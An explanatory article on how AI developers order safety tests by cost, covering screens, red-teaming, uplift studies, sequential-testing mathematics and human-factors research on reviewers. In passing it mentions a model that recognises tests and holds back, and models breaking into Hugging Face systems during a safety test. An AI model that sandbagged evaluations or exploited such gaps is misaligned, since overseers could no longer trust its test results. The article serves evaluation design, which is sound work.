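# Ordering safety gates by cost in AI development and release

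## Safety gates and what they cost

A safety gate is a point in the development or release of an AI model where work stops until someone decides, based on stated evidence, whether it may continue. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at the time, place several gates between the start of training and public release. The evidence at each gate comes mostly from tests, which vary enormously in price. Some automated tests cost less than a dollar to run, while others require specialists who are scarce worldwide.

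A company with both cheap and costly tests has to decide which to run first, and what a result on one should mean for the other. A screen is a cheap, early test that people use to decide what to do next, including whether to run the costlier tests. The full evaluation is the costly test, or set of tests, that the screen stands in for or leads to. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that safety tests inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it.

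NASA reviewed its projects phase by phase in the 1960s, and Robert Cooper of McMaster University named the best-known commercial version of this approach Stage-Gate. Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes a series of stages, typically five, with a gate before each one that is both a quality check and a "Go/Kill" decision. According to Stage-Gate, the firm that promotes the method, the later stages are development, testing and launch, and a team of business leaders from several departments decides at each gate whether to keep investing. In *The Stage-Gate ® Product Innovation System*, Cooper cites an older count in which about 75% of US product developers used some form of the system.

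Cooper also argued, in *New Products*, that the work done before development starts largely determines whether a product succeeds, and that firms spend very little on it. The evidence is a correlation across projects, so it does not prove that more early spending would rescue a weak project. Cooper's gates also differ from AI safety gates in that they protect the firm's own investment, whereas a mistake at a safety gate can harm people who had no say in the decision.

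### The path of a frontier model

Recent documents from Anthropic and OpenAI show broadly similar sequences of steps, though the order varies between companies and many of them overlap.

Checks begin during training. Frontier models go through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards them for succeeding at tasks, and at that stage they may already be able to operate computer systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a gate that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's wider sequence, which goes from research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and automated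 agents) and then to external deployment.

Engineers also save snapshots of the model during training, so testers can start before it is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under stricter and looser safeguards, describes this process fairly fully. Anthropic tested several snapshots and based its final risk judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. One snapshot was "helpful-only", without the usual safeguards, because testers can't see how well a model could do a dangerous task if it refuses. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the same order. Testers look for the upper limit of a model's abilities before the developer adds guardrails, then test the guardrails, and test them again whenever the model or its tools change.

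Testing early saves calendar time but loses some accuracy. Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only version used in its biology exercises had somewhat weaker scientific judgment than the model it released. It said this modestly reduced its confidence in the result.

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest substantial step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, so anyone can repeat it and compare models. For biology, Anthropic's set included virology questions with images and a task in which the model designs DNA fragments that could get past DNA suppliers' screening. The best public prices, collected in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), are for benchmarks of general ability. A run of one customer-service benchmark costs between $0.31 and $180, depending on the model and the software around it, while a benchmark in which a model tries to replicate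 20 research papers costs about $9,500. A sweep of nine models across nine benchmarks came to about $40,000. These prices are for a single pass. Running the sweep eight times would give a more reliable answer but cost roughly $320,000.

Testers can cut these costs much further for fixed question sets than for tests in which the model works through a long task with tools. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted statistical models to eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. They found that for several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the earlier answers, could replace the full set, a saving of 97–99%. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports reductions of at most two to three and a half times for long tasks with tools, compared with 100 to 200 times for fixed questions. The behaviour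 that worries safety teams most tends to show up in long tasks, which makes it hard to screen for cheaply.

The next gate is red-teaming, in which people attack the model or try to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic asked specialists in chemical and biological defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts alive could provide). Two of the chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. One dissent leaves a lot of doubt when so few people are qualified to judge, and it is hard to hire more qualified people. In a related exercise, five PhD-level biologists were paired with experts in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease.

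The exercise has since grown. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Anthropic's next model, which came from two scenarios with 16 participants each and the same 16-hour limit. Excluding grading, that is about 500 hours of skilled labour if everyone worked the full time. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's verdict on biology but was not convinced that the method would catch a real jump in danger before it arrived. A full evaluation costs more than a screen and usually shows more, but it can also be wrong.

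An uplift study is the most direct test of how much a model helps people carry out a hazardous task. In this controlled trial, one group attempts the task, or a safer proxy for it, with the model, while a second group has only other resources such as web search. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution. Neither Anthropic nor the Frontier Model Forum gives a cost for such a trial, though Anthropic classes it among its "high-effort" investigations.

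Outside testers usually get access late in the process. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to approve what METR published. Others have had less time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they got days where they once had weeks, and researchers often shared a single connection with a cap on use.

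Someone then has to sign off. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In a staged rollout, a developer releases the model to a small group first and widens access only if monitoring reveals no faults. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) described something close to this, with the less restricted version going first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and wider access to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September described a faster schedule, with access for a limited set of organisations on the first day and for all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI set that timetable in advance, which makes it weaker than a gate unless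 someone is prepared to halt it.

Checking continues after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial audits, in which auditors look for bad behaviour that the fixed tests do not cover. Some audits examine the company's own testing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

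### What counts as cost

Money is the easiest cost to count and, for a large developer, probably the least important. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even a $40,000 evaluation sweep is small by comparison. Money matters far more to outsiders. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. The head of one testing company also told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

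Calendar time and expert time are tighter limits, since a company cannot quickly hire a second virologist. If the model is safe, each week at a gate also delays its benefits and lets competitors move ahead. Developers sometimes accept such delays. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, eWeek (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards.

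The last cost is exposure, the harm a model can do while people are still testing it. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident as evidence of growing risk, along with early signs that the company's next model might reach its "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. Exposure also grows, less visibly, when staff use a model every day before the slow tests finish. Anthropic's researchers worked extensively with Mythos 5.1 before its release, and their experience was the most significant evidence that it could not replace them. A long, full evaluation is therefore safer for the public only if somebody contains the model in the meantime.

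### Misses and false alarms

A test can pass a dangerous model (a miss) or flag a safe one (a false alarm). "Dangerous" here means that the model would cause serious harm if the company released it as planned. Suppose 1,000 models go through a screen, and 20 are dangerous.

| | Screen flags | Screen passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | 18 | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Truly safe | 98 (false alarms) | 882 | 980 |
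| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of tested models that are dangerous, here 2%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe models that it passes, 882 of 980, also 90%. Even though both rates are 90%, fewer than one in six flagged models is dangerous, because safe models so outnumber dangerous ones that a 10% error rate among them produces 98 false alarms.

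How reliable a pass is also depends on the base rate. In the table, 2 of the 884 models that pass are dangerous, or 1 in 442. If 200 of the models screened were dangerous instead of 20, the same screen would pass 1 dangerous model in every 37. A screen that was good enough for last year's models can therefore become inadequate when more of the new models are capable of serious harm, even if it is just as accurate as before.

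Developers can usually reduce either missed harms or false alarms by changing a gate's threshold for flagging, but the other error then becomes more common. Anthropic chose conservative settings for the filters on Fable 5, which judge users' requests one by one, and accepted that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

### When a pass excuses a model from the next test

The example can be extended by adding a full evaluation that never errs, which is a generous assumption. In a stop-on-failure sequence, a model must pass every test, and testing ends at its first failure. The screen stops 116 models, and the full evaluation tests the other 884 and catches the 2 that the screen missed, leaving 882. If the full evaluation comes first, the same 882 models get through, but the company pays for 1,000 full evaluations instead of 884.

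In a clear-on-pass sequence, passing the screen excuses a model from the full evaluation. Only the 116 flagged models go on. The full evaluation clears the 98 false alarms and confirms the 18 real dangers, at about an eighth of the price. The 2 misses go out to the public, and no one ever looks at them closely. Had the full evaluation come first, with its verdict final, it would have caught all 20. Here order decides what gets caught as well as what the company spends. (The sums are harder when the full evaluation errs too, especially if it errs on the same models as the screen.)

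Real procedures mix the two. Anthropic says that for some models that do not push the frontier, it may omit high-effort work such as uplift trials because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is clear-on-pass reasoning, and it may well be right in most cases. But the skipped trial is also the one most likely to show that the lower-effort evidence was wrong.

### One flagship instead of thousands of candidates

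Much of what people know about ordering tests by cost comes from fields with many candidates, especially drug development. A drug company screens thousands of compounds and expects most to fail. If a cheap test wrongly rejects a good compound, there are others, and any saving per compound adds up over thousands of them.

An AI company tests one model, or a few, and generally expects to release what it tests, though Anthropic has described two models that it has no plans to release. A safety flag seldom leads a company to cancel a flagship model, the outcome Cooper calls "Kill". The company is often deciding how much protection to add. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" capability is held back until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and released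 it with added controls.

An AI company also saves less by skipping the full evaluation. It avoids one evaluation per release, or a handful if it tests several snapshots, compared with 884 for the imaginary company in the table. Its main gain is a few weeks. It has to weigh that gain against the chance that its one model is among the misses, and it has very few past cases of truly dangerous models from which to estimate that chance.

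## The mathematics of test order

If a model must pass every safety test, a company can calculate exactly how much it can save by reordering the tests. Operations researchers found how to do this while working on machines. If a machine runs only when every part works (a series system), an inspector can stop at the first broken part, so the order of the checks matters. A sequence of safety tests that stops at the first failure has the same structure, with tests in place of parts. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews twenty years of work on this problem and its harder variants.

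### The ratio rule

Give each test a cost c and a probability q that the model fails it, so that the probability of a pass is p = 1 − q. Assume for now that the tests never err and that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. The company always pays for the first test. It pays for the second only if the model passes the first, and for the third only if the model passes both. The expected cost of three tests is therefore

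c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

and longer sequences continue the pattern. The cheapest order runs the tests in rising order of c/q, the cost divided by the probability of failure. As Işık (2013), in *Sequential Testing of Series Parallel Systems*, put it, the inspector wants to begin with parts that are cheap to test and likely to fail. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, credit three researchers with finding the rule independently between 1960 and 1969, while Ünlüyurt cites a 1972 paper by Richard Butterworth.

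The proof needs only one swap. Take any order and pick two neighbouring tests, i and then j. Let P be the probability that the model gets as far as this pair. Running i first costs P(cᵢ + pᵢcⱼ) on average, and running j first costs P(cⱼ + pⱼcᵢ). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

P(cᵢqⱼ − cⱼqᵢ)

which is negative exactly when cᵢ/qᵢ is smaller than cⱼ/qⱼ. In that case i should go first. The swap has no effect on the cost of any other test. Earlier tests have already happened, and later ones run only if the model passes both i and j, which has probability pᵢpⱼ in either order. So whenever two neighbours are out of ratio order, swapping them cuts the expected cost, and repeated swaps sort the whole sequence.

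Suppose test A costs 2 and fails 1% of models, test B costs 5 and fails 50%, and test C costs 20 and fails 20%. Their ratios of cost to failure probability are 200, 10 and 100, so the rule orders them B, C, A. The last column of the table repeats the calculations with every failure probability divided by 50.

| Order | Expected cost | Expected cost if failures are 50 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A (ratio rule) | 15.80 | 26.77 |
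| B, A, C | 15.90 | 26.78 |
| A, B, C (cheapest first) | 16.85 | 26.80 |
| C, B, A (dearest first) | 24.80 | 26.95 |
| C, A, B | 25.56 | 26.97 |
| A, C, B | 25.76 | 26.98 |

Ordering the tests from cheapest to most expensive does fairly well here, but only because it happens to put B before C. Test A rarely stops anything, so the 2 units spent on it at the start are nearly always wasted. The worst order also begins with A.

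The company has to estimate the failure probabilities, and a developer with few past failures will estimate them badly. But even quite large errors can leave the best order unchanged. Test B should go first as long as it fails more than 5% of models, so an estimate of 50% could be far too high without changing the order. For cases where small errors could change the order, *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) develops methods that need only a range for each probability and minimize the worst-case expected cost.

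### When failures are rare

In the last column of the table, the best and worst orders differ by less than 1%, because failures are so rare that the company runs almost every test whatever the order. Agnetis and colleagues proved that the best order always costs at least p times as much as any other order, where p is the probability that the model passes every test. With the original numbers, p is 0.396, which leaves room for large savings. With the rarer failures, p is 0.986, so no reordering can save more than about 1.4%.

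Frontier developers are mostly in this second position, since they seldom cancel a model. A flag that leads to extra safeguards doesn't stop the testing, so it doesn't count as a failure in this formula. Such a company might as well run all its tests at the same time, which would cost 27 units instead of 26.77 and could save weeks. It can save a lot of money only by leaving tests out.

### Order and what gets caught

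In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the same 882 passed the stop-on-failure sequence in either order. With any number of tests, the same models pass in every order, even if the tests make mistakes, as long as each test would give the same result on a given model wherever it came in the sequence. *Reliability Diagnostic Strategies for Series Systems Under Imperfect Testing* (Reller, 1987), a Virginia Tech thesis on electronic equipment, also found that the chance of testing every part and finding no fault does not depend on the order.

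The order affects what the company learns. If B stops the model, nobody finds out how it would have done on C. A company that plans to fix the model and try again may want that information enough to keep testing after a failure, but it then gives up the whole saving from ordering the tests. *Sequential diagnosis of k-out-of-n systems with imperfect tests*, by Wei, Talla Nobibon and Leus, points out that when inspectors examine every part anyway, the sequence affects neither the cost nor the result.

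### Prerequisites, partial passes and false alarms

Some tests cannot come first; for example, a red team can't attack safeguards that nobody has built. If B can only follow A, perhaps because it uses software that the company sets up for A, the company can treat A followed by B as a single test. The pair costs 2 + 0.99 × 5 = 6.95 on average and stops the model with probability 0.505, which gives a ratio of about 14, so the pair still goes before C. The prerequisite raises the expected cost from 15.80 to 16.85.

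Ünlüyurt describes an efficient method for cases in which each test has at most one direct prerequisite. With arbitrary prerequisites the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of tests grows. A developer with ten tests can still use a computer to check all 3.6 million orders. Dependence between test results is a more practical difficulty. If C mostly fails models that B would already have stopped, C is less useful after B than its overall failure rate suggests. The company would need to know how often C fails models that have passed B, which it may never have measured.

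A company might require only two passes out of three. Approving a model then takes two passes, which are cheapest to get from A and B. Rejecting it takes two failures, which are cheapest to get from B and C. B is useful either way, so the company runs it first, then runs A if the model passes or C if it fails. Ünlüyurt reports that this method gives the lowest expected cost for any required number of passes.

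False alarms add to the cost of a test. Suppose a screen costs 2 but wrongly flags one safe model in ten, and clearing up each false alarm costs 50. The screen then costs about 7 on average for each safe model. Reller describes earlier work by Firstman and Gluss in which the ratio rule still holds if the cost includes this extra amount and testing resumes after the mistake is discovered.

Reller's own problem was harder, because a false alarm ended the testing. The machine had eight parts, exactly one of which was broken, and a false alarm meant replacing a working part at a penalty of $100. Starting with the tests whose flags are most likely to be right keeps that penalty down, but keeping testing costs down may require a very different order, and no simple ratio settles the conflict. In one example, the order with the lowest testing cost began with the two cheapest tests, which had false-alarm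 rates of 35% and 30%. Testing cost $10.56 on average, but false alarms cost another $62.48, and the total came to $73.45. The ordinary ratio rule, which ignores errors, gave a total of $32.65, and the best order gave $30.23.

The noisy tests kept testing costs low partly because their false alarms ended testing early. A cheap screen that flags many safe models could give a developer the same misleading savings, although Reller's assumption of exactly one fault does not fit AI models well.

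### Combining two tests that make mistakes

The number of extra misses in a clear-on-pass sequence depends on the accuracy of both tests. The two tests have sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and specificities t₁ and t₂. The combined figures below assume that the tests make their mistakes independently. The examples use sensitivities of 0.80 for the screen and 0.95 for the full evaluation, and a specificity of 0.90 for both.

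| | Either flag counts (stop-on-failure) | Both tests must flag (clear-on-pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined sensitivity | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) | s₁ × s₂ |
| Example | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Combined specificity | t₁ × t₂ | 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) |
| Example | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Out of 100 dangerous models, the screen flags 80 for the full evaluation, which catches 95% of them, or 76. The full evaluation alone would have caught 95, so adding the screen first lets 19 more dangerous models through. Whether the saving is worth that depends on the base rate and on the harm such models would do. Improving the full evaluation could catch at most four more, because it is only run on the 80 models the screen flags. The same limit applies in medicine. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on tests for neglected tropical diseases, recommends starting with a highly sensitive test and keeping the more expensive one for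 people it flags.

In this example, clear-on-pass wrongly stops 1% of safe models, whereas the either-flag rule stops 19%. A company that strongly wants to avoid false alarms therefore has a reason to choose clear-on-pass even if the full evaluation is fairly cheap.

The extra misses occur because passing the screen means skipping the full evaluation, not because the screen comes first. If the company ran the full evaluation first but let a later pass on the screen overrule it, it would still catch only 76. No sensible company would do this, so in practice moving the full evaluation first raises the number caught to 95, because its result stands.

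A screen can also be weak even when most of the items it passes are good. Wei and colleagues give the example of a test for a smartphone's Wi-Fi module. Of the modules that pass, 90% work, but three quarters of all modules work before any testing, and the test misses 32.5% of the broken ones. A developer that has released many harmless models after a clean screen therefore knows rather little about whether the screen would catch a dangerous one.

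### Tests that miss the same models

The formulas in the table assume that the two tests' mistakes are unrelated. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers often assume this because it simplifies the mathematics, and that manufacturers do not usually report how their tests' errors depend on each other. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a sheep disease, uses corrected versions. A covariance term measures how much more often the two tests agree about truly infected animals than chance would predict. The corrected sensitivities are

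both must flag: s₁s₂ + covariance

either flag counts: 1 − [(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + covariance]

Suppose that the screen also misses every dangerous model that the full evaluation misses. The covariance is then 0.04. The either-flag rule catches 95 dangerous models out of 100 instead of 99, the same number the full evaluation would catch alone, so the screen adds nothing. Clear-on-pass improves slightly, from 76 to 80, because some of the models that the screen wrongly clears would have passed the full evaluation anyway. The full evaluation catches only 15 of the 20 models that the screen misses, so its sensitivity for that group falls from 95% to 75%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect, in which the second of two tests that tend to agree is less sensitive among people who passed the first.

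*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) works through the real case of a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test flagged 9 of the 10 patients who had cancer. If the second test's errors had been independent of the first's, counting a flag from either test should have raised the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99. It stayed at 0.90 because the second test missed the same patient, and the repeat added 48 false alarms. Nobody could have learned this from the first test's accuracy alone. Ten cancers are still too few for a firm estimate of sensitivity, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.98.

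The possible error grows with the number of checks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they coincide perfectly, which makes nine of the techniques redundant. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many share the same weaknesses. Their comparison is theoretical and does not include safety tests.

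*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A developer that uses several AI models to grade its tests should therefore not treat their grades as independent.

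A weaker test can be the better addition if it misses different models. If the first test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a flag from either test counts, adding a second test that is just as sensitive but misses the same models leaves the combined sensitivity at 0.80. Adding an independent test with a sensitivity of only 0.50 raises it to 0.90. Two sets of written questions may well both miss a model that recognises tests and holds back. A test that uses a different method has a better chance of catching what the first one missed.

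### Repairs that void earlier passes

Developers often respond to a failed test by changing the model, such as by training it further or adding safeguards, and then continue testing. Any tests passed before the change were passed by an earlier version of the model. The classic formula leaves this out, but the swap argument covers it.

Suppose each failure leads to one successful repair, after which the company repeats the failed test and every test before it. If i comes before j, a failure on j means repeating i, which adds an expected cost of qⱼcᵢ. In the other order, the added expected cost is qᵢcⱼ. Test i should therefore go first when qⱼcᵢ is smaller than qᵢcⱼ, which is the ratio rule again. For tests A, B and C, the total expected cost is 34.77 under the ratio rule, 35.92 when they run from cheapest to most expensive, and 43.77 when they run from most expensive to cheapest.

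This version of the problem suits frontier developers better than the original. They may change a model often, so the "failures" that matter here can be common enough for the ratio rule to save a worthwhile amount of testing.

Repeating the tests protects against new faults, but it takes time, and a hurried company may skip it. Suppose each repair has a 10% chance of creating a danger that only the other test can detect. If the company runs C before B and repeats neither, B leads to a repair half the time, so a new danger goes undetected in 5% of cases. If B comes first, C checks the model after B's repairs, and only the repairs that follow C go unchecked, which lowers the figure to 2%. So when a company does not plan to repeat its tests, the tests most likely to force a change should come early, even if they are expensive.

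Further training, for any reason, has the same effect as a repair. A pass on an early snapshot is evidence about that snapshot, and a developer that relies on it for a later model assumes that the training in between did not add the danger the test looked for.

### A fixed release date

A deadline can also change which dangers are caught, because the last tests may never run. Suppose the costs of A, B and C are in days, so that running all three in sequence takes 27 days, and the company must release the model in 25. Assume as well that each test covers a separate danger and that a flag leads to a safeguard against that danger alone. Running the shortest tests first completes A and B by day 7, leaves too little time for C, and catches 0.51 dangers on average. Running B and then C takes exactly 25 days and catches an average of 0.70.

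With a deadline, the severity of each danger also matters. It played no part in the ratio rule because any model that got through had passed every test. The company should now rank tests by the expected harm they avert per day, which is the probability that the test catches a danger, multiplied by the harm that danger would do, divided by the days the test takes. If the danger that C detects would do 20 times as much harm as either of the others, C scores 0.2 per day, B scores 0.1 and A scores 0.005. If only 20 days are available, the company should spend them all on C, which would avert 4 units of expected harm, compared with 0.51 from running B and A.

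This ranking is a rule of thumb that can fail when a long test doesn't fit into the remaining time. Suppose C's danger is only five times as harmful as the others. B now ranks first, but starting with B leaves 15 days, which is too few for C. The company then runs B and A and averts 0.51 units, when C alone would have averted 1. With a handful of tests, it is safer to list every combination that fits and pick the best.

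The ranking is exact in a different situation, when the model is already in use and each danger does harm every day until a test finds it. Running i before j delays finding j's danger by the time i takes, so by the swap argument, the test that ends more expected daily harm per day of testing should go first. Agnetis and colleagues trace the equivalent rule for searches to papers from 1956 and 1959. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives it for a machine with exactly one faulty part. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) uses it to decide where to look for a misplaced object, ranking views by the chance of detection per unit of cost. Its proof holds only in a simplified setting. In practice the views overlap, so failing to find the object from one spot lowers the value of looking from the next. Safety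 tests also overlap, so a company should recalculate the ranking after each result.

Running tests in parallel may remove the need to choose which ones to drop. Agnetis and colleagues studied such a deadline, where inspectors have several test benches and must complete every test in time. Because no test is dropped, the deadline raises the expected cost without causing extra misses. For an AI developer, parallel testing works well for automated benchmarks but less well for tests that all need the same few specialists.

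All of these calculations use a fixed number for each test's sensitivity. But a human tester's sensitivity may depend on whether they know someone else has already checked the model. If it does, the order of the tests can change what gets caught, even if the company runs every test.

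## Experiments on people and AI agents who check in sequence

A tester who knows that a colleague has already checked a model may look less carefully, and a manager who has already backed the model may be slow to change their mind. Researchers have tested both possibilities in the laboratory, mostly with simulated medical images, circuit boards and new products, and have more recently run related experiments on AI agents. None of these experiments involved a real decision to release an AI model, so the results may not apply directly to such decisions.

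### Inspecting after someone else

Psychologists use the term social loafing for a drop in effort when people do a task in a team instead of alone. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, looked for it with a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, using the mouse to sharpen a small area at a time, and had to ignore the similar letter F. One image in ten contained a target. Some people worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. (The computers were not really connected, and Cymek combined the pairs' results afterwards.)

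In the first experiment, with 60 participants, nobody saw their partner's results. Neither the first nor the second inspectors put in less effort than people working alone. A lone inspector found about 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%, slightly more than the 64% that two independent inspectors would find together. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 on average compared with 1.6.

In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the images but omitted all nine targets in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine targets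 and lone inspectors found 3.21. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors may therefore have come from first inspectors working harder because they knew somebody would see their marks.

These results only partly replicated an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which people checked the quality of chemicals after a nearly faultless partner whose results they could see. They checked less often as time went on and missed more defects than people working alone. Those participants were also doing two other tasks, and Cymek suspects that the heavier workload explains the different results. The newer experiments had about 20 people in each group, so they could reliably detect only large differences and may have missed a moderate drop in effort.

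A machine can have a similar effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to check circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot arm had supposedly inspected the boards. The robot's marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

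The two groups searched the same area for the same time and said they had tried equally hard. Cymek and colleagues think the students who followed the robot looked at the boards without fully taking them in. If that is right, an AI company couldn't detect the problem by counting the hours its testers worked or the transcripts they opened. But the finding needs a larger replication, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the two-sided p-value would be above the usual 0.05 threshold.

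Cymek describes a document-checking study in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. A company that improves its first check may therefore lose some of the benefit because later reviewers work less carefully.

Cymek's first experiment gives some support for hiding the first result from later evaluators, but this is hard to do completely in a sequence of gates. In a stop-on-failure sequence, evaluators know that any model they receive has passed the screen, and in a clear-on-pass sequence they know that the screen flagged it. They can still work without seeing the scores or the earlier testers' notes.

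Specialists testing a frontier model may loaf less than students looking for letters in an hour-long session, because their names may be on the report and people loaf less when others can judge their individual contribution. But the specialists may also be working on several tasks before a deadline, which is closer to the conditions in which the larger effect appeared.

### When targets are rare

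In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect is a concern in breast-cancer screening, where Cymek gives a rate of 3 to 5 cancers per 1,000 cases. It is also a concern at airports, which insert fake weapons into X-ray images partly so that screeners see threats more often.

A screen changes the share of dangerous models among those that evaluators see next. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, that share falls from 2% to about 0.2% in a stop-on-failure sequence. If the low-prevalence effect applies to the evaluators, a good screen makes them worse at catching the dangerous models it missed. In a clear-on-pass sequence, the share rises to about 16%, so evaluators are likely to be more alert.

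A reviewer may read thousands of transcripts from one model after an automated filter has removed the obviously bad ones. This is much more like reading X-rays than evaluating frontier models is, because no evaluator works through 884 models in a row. A reviewer who finds nothing for days may well start to miss problems.

Cymek's experiments can't show how large the effect would be, because the share of images with targets never changed. The low detection rate among lone inspectors may have had other causes, including time pressure, since a coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long.

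### Stopping a project that is under way

Good testing achieves little if the people in charge won't act on a bad result. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a failing course of action despite bad news. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) studied it among senior executives who had to decide whether to withdraw a new product that was doing badly. According to figures in *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), between 45% and 100% kept the product going, depending on the condition. In a control group of 41, 34% did. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop.

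The 1997 study also tested five remedies. Better information did not help much, and neither did asking executives to set their own stopping rule at launch, because some later ignored it. A new decision-maker worked best, followed closely by a predetermined stopping rule, but neither reduced commitment to the control group's level.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues then investigated why people persist. They recruited 142 MBA students and mid-level managers for a case about a fictional valve company considering a $2.5 million investment in a new product. Two years after the launch, market share was well below the forecast because of a production fault that nobody could correct. The company could sell the equipment for more than it could expect to earn by continuing. Of the 130 participants in the final analysis, 52% continued. In a separate control group of 20, 40% continued, roughly the same result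 as in 1997.

Early optimism drove persistence by leading people to read the bad news too favourably, even if they had not made the launch decision. The researchers also tested a common explanation, that managers continue in order to defend their own earlier decision. Some participants made the launch decision and took charge of the product, with a likely promotion if it succeeded. Others only gave anonymous estimates to a boss, who decided. People in the first group were more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how good each person thought the product's prospects were.

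This suggests that the order of safety tests could matter even if the company runs all of them. An executive who has seen clean results from a cheap early screen may judge an ambiguous red-team report more leniently three weeks later. Bringing in a new decision-maker would help less if that person had been reading the encouraging results all along.

Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, followed 285 business people on executive MBA programmes through three consecutive gates. They managed a fictional project to develop a car sensor while its forecasts steadily worsened. At the first gate, 84% of those responsible for starting the project voted to continue, compared with 69% of those who were not. Participants were also more likely to continue a highly innovative product (82%) than a less innovative one (72%). By the second gate, support for the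 two products had fallen to 43% and 30%, and personal responsibility no longer made a significant difference. At the third gate, neither responsibility nor innovativeness made a significant difference.

Schmidt and Calantone suggest in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* that excitement about really new products may be part of the reason. If so, frontier models are particularly prone to the problem, because much of their appeal is their novelty.

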